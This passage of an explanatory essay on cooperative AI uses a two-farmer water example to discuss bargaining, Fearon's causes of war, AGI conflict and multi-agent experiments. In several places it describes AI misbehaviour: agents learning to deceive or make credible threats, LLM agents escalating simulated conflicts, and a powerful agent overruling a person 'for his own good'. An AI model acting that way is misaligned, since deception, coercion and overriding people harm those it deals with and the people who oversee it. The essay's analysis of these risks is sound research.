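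Threats can also influence a bargain even when no one makes an explicit threat. In one version of Nash's theory, each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, to get a better deal. Treutlein shows that the resulting agreement can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own aims without bargaining. Laws against extortion help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

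### When power shifts or contracts fail

Agents who compromise can behave the same way as agents whose values have converged, until circumstances change. If Ann and Ben both wanted the largest total harvest, they would split the last ten units of water. They may also split the water because each wants a large harvest of their own and neither could get a better deal.

| What changes | Both want the largest total harvest | Each wants their own harvest, and they have agreed to split |
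|---|---|---|
| **Ben buys the powerful pump** | He still splits the water, because that produces the most barley. | He has a reason to demand new terms. |
| **Nobody can enforce agreements** | They carry on as before. | Each keeps the agreement only while breaking it would cost more than it gains. |
| **Ann stops caring about the total** | She starts to compete for the water. | Nothing changes, since she never cared about it. |

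Convergence is therefore safer than compromise when power shifts. When values change, a compromise can be safer, because an enforceable contract would still bind Ann if she stopped caring about anyone's harvest but her own.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break. If so, a compromise could survive later shifts in power just as well as convergence would. But an unbreakable contract would also preserve any inequality of power that existed when the parties signed it. If Ben bought his pump the day before they signed, Ann would be held to the coin toss.

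Timing also matters because people do not yet know what they would value after long reflection, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to being behind a veil of ignorance. People might now accept a fair procedure for deciding between their future values, because nobody knows whose values it will favour. After reflecting, those who see that it favours someone else may refuse it.

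## What cooperative AI can rely on

Suppose Ann and Ben stop negotiating in person and each give the job to an AI agent. The two agents will divide the water, decide who pays for repairs and renew the terms every year. The designer of Ann's agent could expect two highly capable agents to end up wanting the same thing, in which case they need little more than a way to talk. Or she could expect them to keep wanting different things, and give Ann's agent rules for dividing the gains and ways of holding the other side to a deal. Researchers in cooperative AI mostly take the second approach and treat what each agent ultimately wants as given.

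### Loyal agents with different users

Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. Allan Dafoe and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call this a vertical problem, because one party has authority over the other. Ann's relationship with Ben is horizontal, since neither works for the other. If designers solve the vertical problem perfectly, Ann's and Ben's agents will each want exactly what the person they work for wants, so they will still disagree over the last ten units of water.

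Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, therefore argue that alignment is not enough for safety when several agents interact. They expect well-aligned agents to cooperate and compete much as their users do. Agents could also worsen some conflicts by removing the effort that once limited selfish behaviour. In one of their examples, an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If many people had such an assistant, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty, even though each assistant was perfectly loyal to its user.

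The damage can also be out of proportion to the disagreement. Hammond and colleagues note that capable, aligned agents can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes even if their objectives are arbitrarily similar. Suppose two farmers, Ann and Ben, must open a sluice together on one of two dates. The first date would give Ann 100 sacks of barley and Ben 99, and the second would give Ann 99 and Ben 100. If their agents insist on different dates, the crop fails and the farmers lose all 199 sacks over a difference of one sack each. Agents that can talk should be able to agree in a case this easy, but a small disagreement doesn't guarantee that they will.

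Several studies have found that AI models tend to have similar values, but that doesn't do much to help agents cooperate either, because an agent working for Ann takes its aims from Ann.

### Understanding another agent

Dafoe and colleagues list four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In their sense, an agent has understanding when it adequately takes into account the consequences of its actions, how others will behave, or the beliefs and preferences that explain their behaviour. This does not require deliberate thought, so an agent also counts as understanding others if training has adapted it to what they do. The definition does not require an agent to adopt the preferences it understands, so Ann's agent can know exactly how much Ben wants the water and still try to get it for Ann.

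Dafoe and colleagues use a game to show how understanding can make cooperation possible. In the game, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problems C and D. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does. Row is equally happy with either problem, as long as they work together. If Row doesn't know what Column prefers and thinks both choices equally likely, Row expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, and so chooses D. Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. If Row had known Column's preferences, both would have chosen C and got 1 each. Row wouldn't have needed to be certain, because C is the better choice for Row if Column is more than about 52 percent likely to choose it.

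Understanding helps so much here because one outcome is best for both players. This is the condition in Bassan and colleagues' theorem about when information helps everyone. Understanding helps less in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each would most like to drive straight while the other swerves. Both may understand this fully and still crash. Talking may not help either, since a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard. A driver who can visibly commit to going straight will make the other swerve, but this avoids the crash by giving her the outcome she wanted.

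Deeper understanding can prevent cooperation. Suppose two agents know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because the other can't return the favour later. If each knows that the other sees this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Each step back requires another layer of knowledge about what the other knows. Agents who can't follow the reasoning all the way back may therefore cooperate for a while, whereas agents who can would defect from the first round.

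The same abilities are useful for exploitation. If Ben's agent learns that losing this harvest would ruin Ann, it could look for a deal that protects her, or demand nine of the ten units because she can't risk a fight. Dafoe and colleagues point out that an agent that learns to send believable messages is also learning to deceive, and that the means of making a promise credible also make threats credible.

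They still propose, as a working hypothesis, that large and widespread improvements in cooperative skill are good on balance. They argue that gains from cooperation add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons. This is plausible for agents of similar ability whose threats would only transfer wealth. It is less plausible if Ben's agent is far more capable than Ann's, or if the deal affects people outside it. For example, sellers who cooperate to fix prices make their customers pay more.

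### Why rational parties fight

It seems odd that two agents would ever fight if they understand that fighting will harm them both. Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting.

Suppose Ann and Ben both claim a harvest of 100 sacks. If they go to court, each has an even chance of winning the whole harvest, and each pays 10 sacks in costs whoever wins. Each therefore expects 40 sacks on average, and both would prefer any settlement that gives each more than 40. Ann's share could be anything between 40 and 60, a range equal to the 20 sacks they would pay in total costs.

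Fearon showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and asked why rational parties might fail to reach one. One reason is private information that someone has an incentive to misrepresent. Suppose Ben has found an old deed to the field, and Ann thinks it equally likely to be strong or weak. With a strong deed, he has an 80 percent chance of winning and expects 70 sacks from going to court. With a weak one, his chance is still 50 percent and he expects 40. Ann can make one offer, and Ben accepts if it gives him at least as much as he expects from court.

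| Ann offers Ben | If the deed is weak, Ann gets | If the deed is strong, Ann gets | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70 sacks** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **40 sacks** | 60 | 10, after going to court | 35 |

Ann does better on average by offering 40, so they go to court whenever the deed is strong, though both would have preferred a settlement that gave Ben 75 sacks. Ben can't avoid the case by telling her the deed is strong, because he would have a reason to say the same about a weak one. Fearon connects this with Aumann's theorem, which implies that rational states cannot openly hold different estimates of who would win a war. If they miscalculate, one of them must know something the other doesn't.

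Parties may also be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose Ben will be able to afford a much better lawyer next year. He could promise to accept an even split now and never reopen the case, but if nobody can hold him to that promise, Ann may prefer to sue while their chances are equal. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because its rising rival cannot credibly promise restraint later.

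Fearon's last explanation is that some stakes are indivisible, such as which prince gets the Spanish throne. He found this the least convincing of the three, because the parties could compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Clifton explains in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that two countries could draw lots for a holy site, but unless something bound them to the result, the loser would have no reason to give up the site.

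Solving these problems would keep Ann and Ben out of court without giving them the same interests. If Ben could prove that his deed was strong, Ann would offer him 70 sacks and he would accept, but he would still prefer 71 and she would still prefer to give him 69. Both want to avoid the legal costs, but they remain completely opposed over how to divide the harvest.

### What greater capability would solve

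Jesse Clifton, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked which causes of conflict would remain between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. He thinks AGIs may be much better than people at proving what they know and at binding themselves to agreements.

If Ben can show Ann his deed, he will do so when it is strong, so she can infer from his silence that it is weak. Economists call this *unravelling*. It can fail if showing the deed would also reveal something Ann could use against him. AI agents might avoid this problem by having copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to reach a settlement. Two systems might also make an agreement binding by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

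Clifton sees three obstacles:

- An agent that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind its rivals, especially while AI is advancing quickly.
- AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design successors.
- The willingness of a very complex system to fight may be impossible to summarise, so that others could discover it only by running expensive simulations.

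*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives a less hopeful account. It argues that failures of information are especially likely in conflicts between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Sudden increases in AI's power could also make it hard for each side to believe the other's promises.

Even with perfect proof and perfect commitment, agents could still commit to incompatible demands. Suppose a court case would now cost each farmer 40 sacks, so each expects only 10 from it. Before the agents meet, each farmer irrevocably instructs their own agent either to hold out for 60 sacks or to be flexible. Two flexible agents will split the harvest evenly, and a flexible agent will accept 40 sacks from one that holds out. If both agents hold out, the farmers go to court.

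Let *p* be the probability Ann assigns to Ben's agent being flexible. Holding out gives her an expected 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*) sacks, and being flexible gives her 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*). Holding out is better if *p* is above 0.75. If each farmer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the other's agent is flexible, both will tell their agents to hold out, and each will get an expected 10 sacks. Both chose sensibly given what they believed, and discussion can't help once the instructions are irrevocable.

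Clifton suggests that agents could make layered commitments, in which a second procedure takes over if their first demands clash. He also warns that a partial improvement in credibility could make conflict worse. An agent whose threats others believe has more reason to make them, and it will sometimes have to carry one out.

Some preferences also make settlements harder to reach. In the first court case, where each farmer pays 10 sacks in costs, each agent might maximise its owner's harvest minus *s* times the other farmer's, so that *s* measures spite. An agent without spite will settle for anything above 40 sacks, while one with an *s* of 0.5 demands about 47. If *s* is 1 for both agents, an even split is the only settlement that neither would reject, and if *s* is above 1 for both, there is none. Agents that spiteful would not settle even if they knew everything about each other.

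Clifton thinks extreme spite is unlikely, but milder forms could arise by accident. If developers select agents for doing better than their opponents, an agent can succeed by improving its own results or by harming an opponent.

### Fair agents that fail with each other

Agents can also fail to cooperate when neither is spiteful or even selfish. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that try to be fair but have different standards of fairness. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between B and S.

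| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Someone who wants the largest total will recommend that both choose B, while someone who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will recommend S. The Nash bargaining solution is to toss a coin between the two, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either B or S. All three standards are impartial, since none depends on which player is which.

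Stastny and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. One of their two methods resembles tit-for-tat. The designer gives the agent a *welfare function*, a formula for how good an outcome is for the pair. The agent learns one policy that maximises welfare and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to the second when it detects that its partner has defected. Some agents maximised the total payoff, while others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality.

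The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, as might happen if two companies released agents without consulting each other. In the prisoner's dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs typically cooperated. In games where standards of fairness could conflict, pairs with the same standard did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different standards generally did much worse.

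The most detailed results come from a game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. The agents must step on a "cooperation" coin together to take it, while only the agent of the matching colour can take a "disagreement" coin. The total payoff is highest if they always take the cooperation coins, but one agent then gains more than the other. Under the standard that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged agent is sometimes allowed to take a disagreement coin.

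In the scores below, 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the standards, and 0 means cooperation broke down completely.

| First agent's standard | Second agent maximises the total | Second agent penalises inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

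Cooperation almost disappeared when the first agent maximised the total and the second penalised inequality. When the standards were swapped, the score was 0.92, so a disagreement about fairness is not always harmful. Stastny and colleagues observed that agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for defection and punished it, which could explain the difference. A disadvantaged agent that takes coins it thinks it is owed will provoke a partner that disagrees. There is no such conflict if the partner would allow this but the disadvantaged agent never does it.

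The researchers call agents that accept either standard *norm-adaptive*. Before punishing its partner, a norm-adaptive agent checks whether the partner is merely following another standard on the agent's own list. If so, the agent picks from the list again. Replacing one member of the worst pair with a norm-adaptive agent raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which member they replaced.

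But a flexible agent is open to exploitation, because it ends up following whatever standard a stubborn partner insists on. The scores don't reveal this, since they measure how good an outcome is by the standard that favours it most, and not who gave way. It is easier to see in the game with B and S. Suppose Ann's agent is Player 1 and Ben's is Player 2, and two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either option. Ignoring the rounds they lose before settling, the average payoffs per round are:

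| | Ben's agent accepts only S | Ben's agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's agent accepts only B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Ann's agent accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Ann does best with a stubborn agent if Ben's is flexible and with a flexible agent if Ben's is stubborn, and the same is true for Ben. The agents' designers are therefore playing chicken. Each wants the other to build the flexible agent, but if both build stubborn ones, both farmers get nothing. Stastny and colleagues argue that there is a fundamental trade-off here, because beyond a certain point a policy can work well with more kinds of partner only by letting some of them take advantage of it.

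These are early results from small two-player games. The agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of standards and the rule for switching between them. Agents built on language models could ask each other what they consider fair, which might prevent them from mistaking fairness for defection. Asking would not remove the incentive to build a stubborn agent, which could defend its demands with a persuasive argument about fairness.

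### Experiments with language models

In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, extra training on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other to the left. Models without the extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised models failed in 31 of 40.

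In GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Each can gain by taking more, but the resource collapses if together they take too much. Of the 15 models tested, even the best kept the resource going in only 54 percent of cases. In another 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had models run eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some extent, even when peaceful options were available.

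The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Greater capability should fix some of the failures more easily than others. The drivers both wanted to let the ambulance through and only needed to agree on a side, so that problem should disappear once they can communicate. The fishing problem is harder, because an agent that understands the lake perfectly can still gain by taking a little more than its share.

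### What each assumption costs if it is wrong

If the designer of Ann's agent expects interests to converge, she will build an agent that shares what it knows, listens to the other side and relies on discussion to reach agreement. If she designs for interests that stay different, she will also give it a list of acceptable ways to divide the gains, a way to check what the other agent tells it, and the ability to sign binding contracts.

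| | The agents come to want the same thing | The agents still want different things |
|---|---|---|
| **She expected convergence** | They cooperate at little cost. | They have no agreed way to divide the gains, and the more open agent is easy to exploit. |
| **She built for difference** | They waste some effort on checks and contracts. | They can settle and avoid the cost of a fight. |

In the first court case, the two farmers would lose 20 sacks between them. If preparing the agents to bargain uses up 2 sacks and would reliably keep the farmers out of court, it is worthwhile if the chance of a court case would otherwise be above 10 percent. A designer would need to be very sure that the agents will converge before skipping the preparation. Loyal agents of different users are among the least likely to converge, because their users want them to pursue different aims.

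An agent that expects convergence may also misread disagreement. If it assumes that anyone who understood the situation would agree with it, it will take Ben's continued demand for water as a sign of ignorance or bad faith. It might keep explaining after he has understood, or punish him, as some agents in the coin game punished partners that were trying to be fair. A powerful agent might overrule him for his own good, as Berlin feared rulers would.

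Designing AI for agents whose interests differ also carries risks, since an agent that can commit to a contract may also be able to commit to a threat. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that joint commitments, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones. Clifton proposes guidance for the people who oversee AI systems on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage. He also proposes that developers identify and remove training methods that reward spite. Hammond and colleagues think it may be better not to deploy agents at all if their users are bitterly opposed to one another.

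A designer could rely on superrationality alone to lead similar agents to cooperate only if she knew that the other agent reasons as hers does, which is hard to establish if another company built it.

One of the two mistakes is also easier for the farmers to correct. If Ann and Ben sign a contract and later come to want the same thing, they can release each other from it. If they rely on convergence and it doesn't happen, it may be too late to write a contract, because both will know whose agent bargains better. They would do best to agree on the rules before either chooses an agent.
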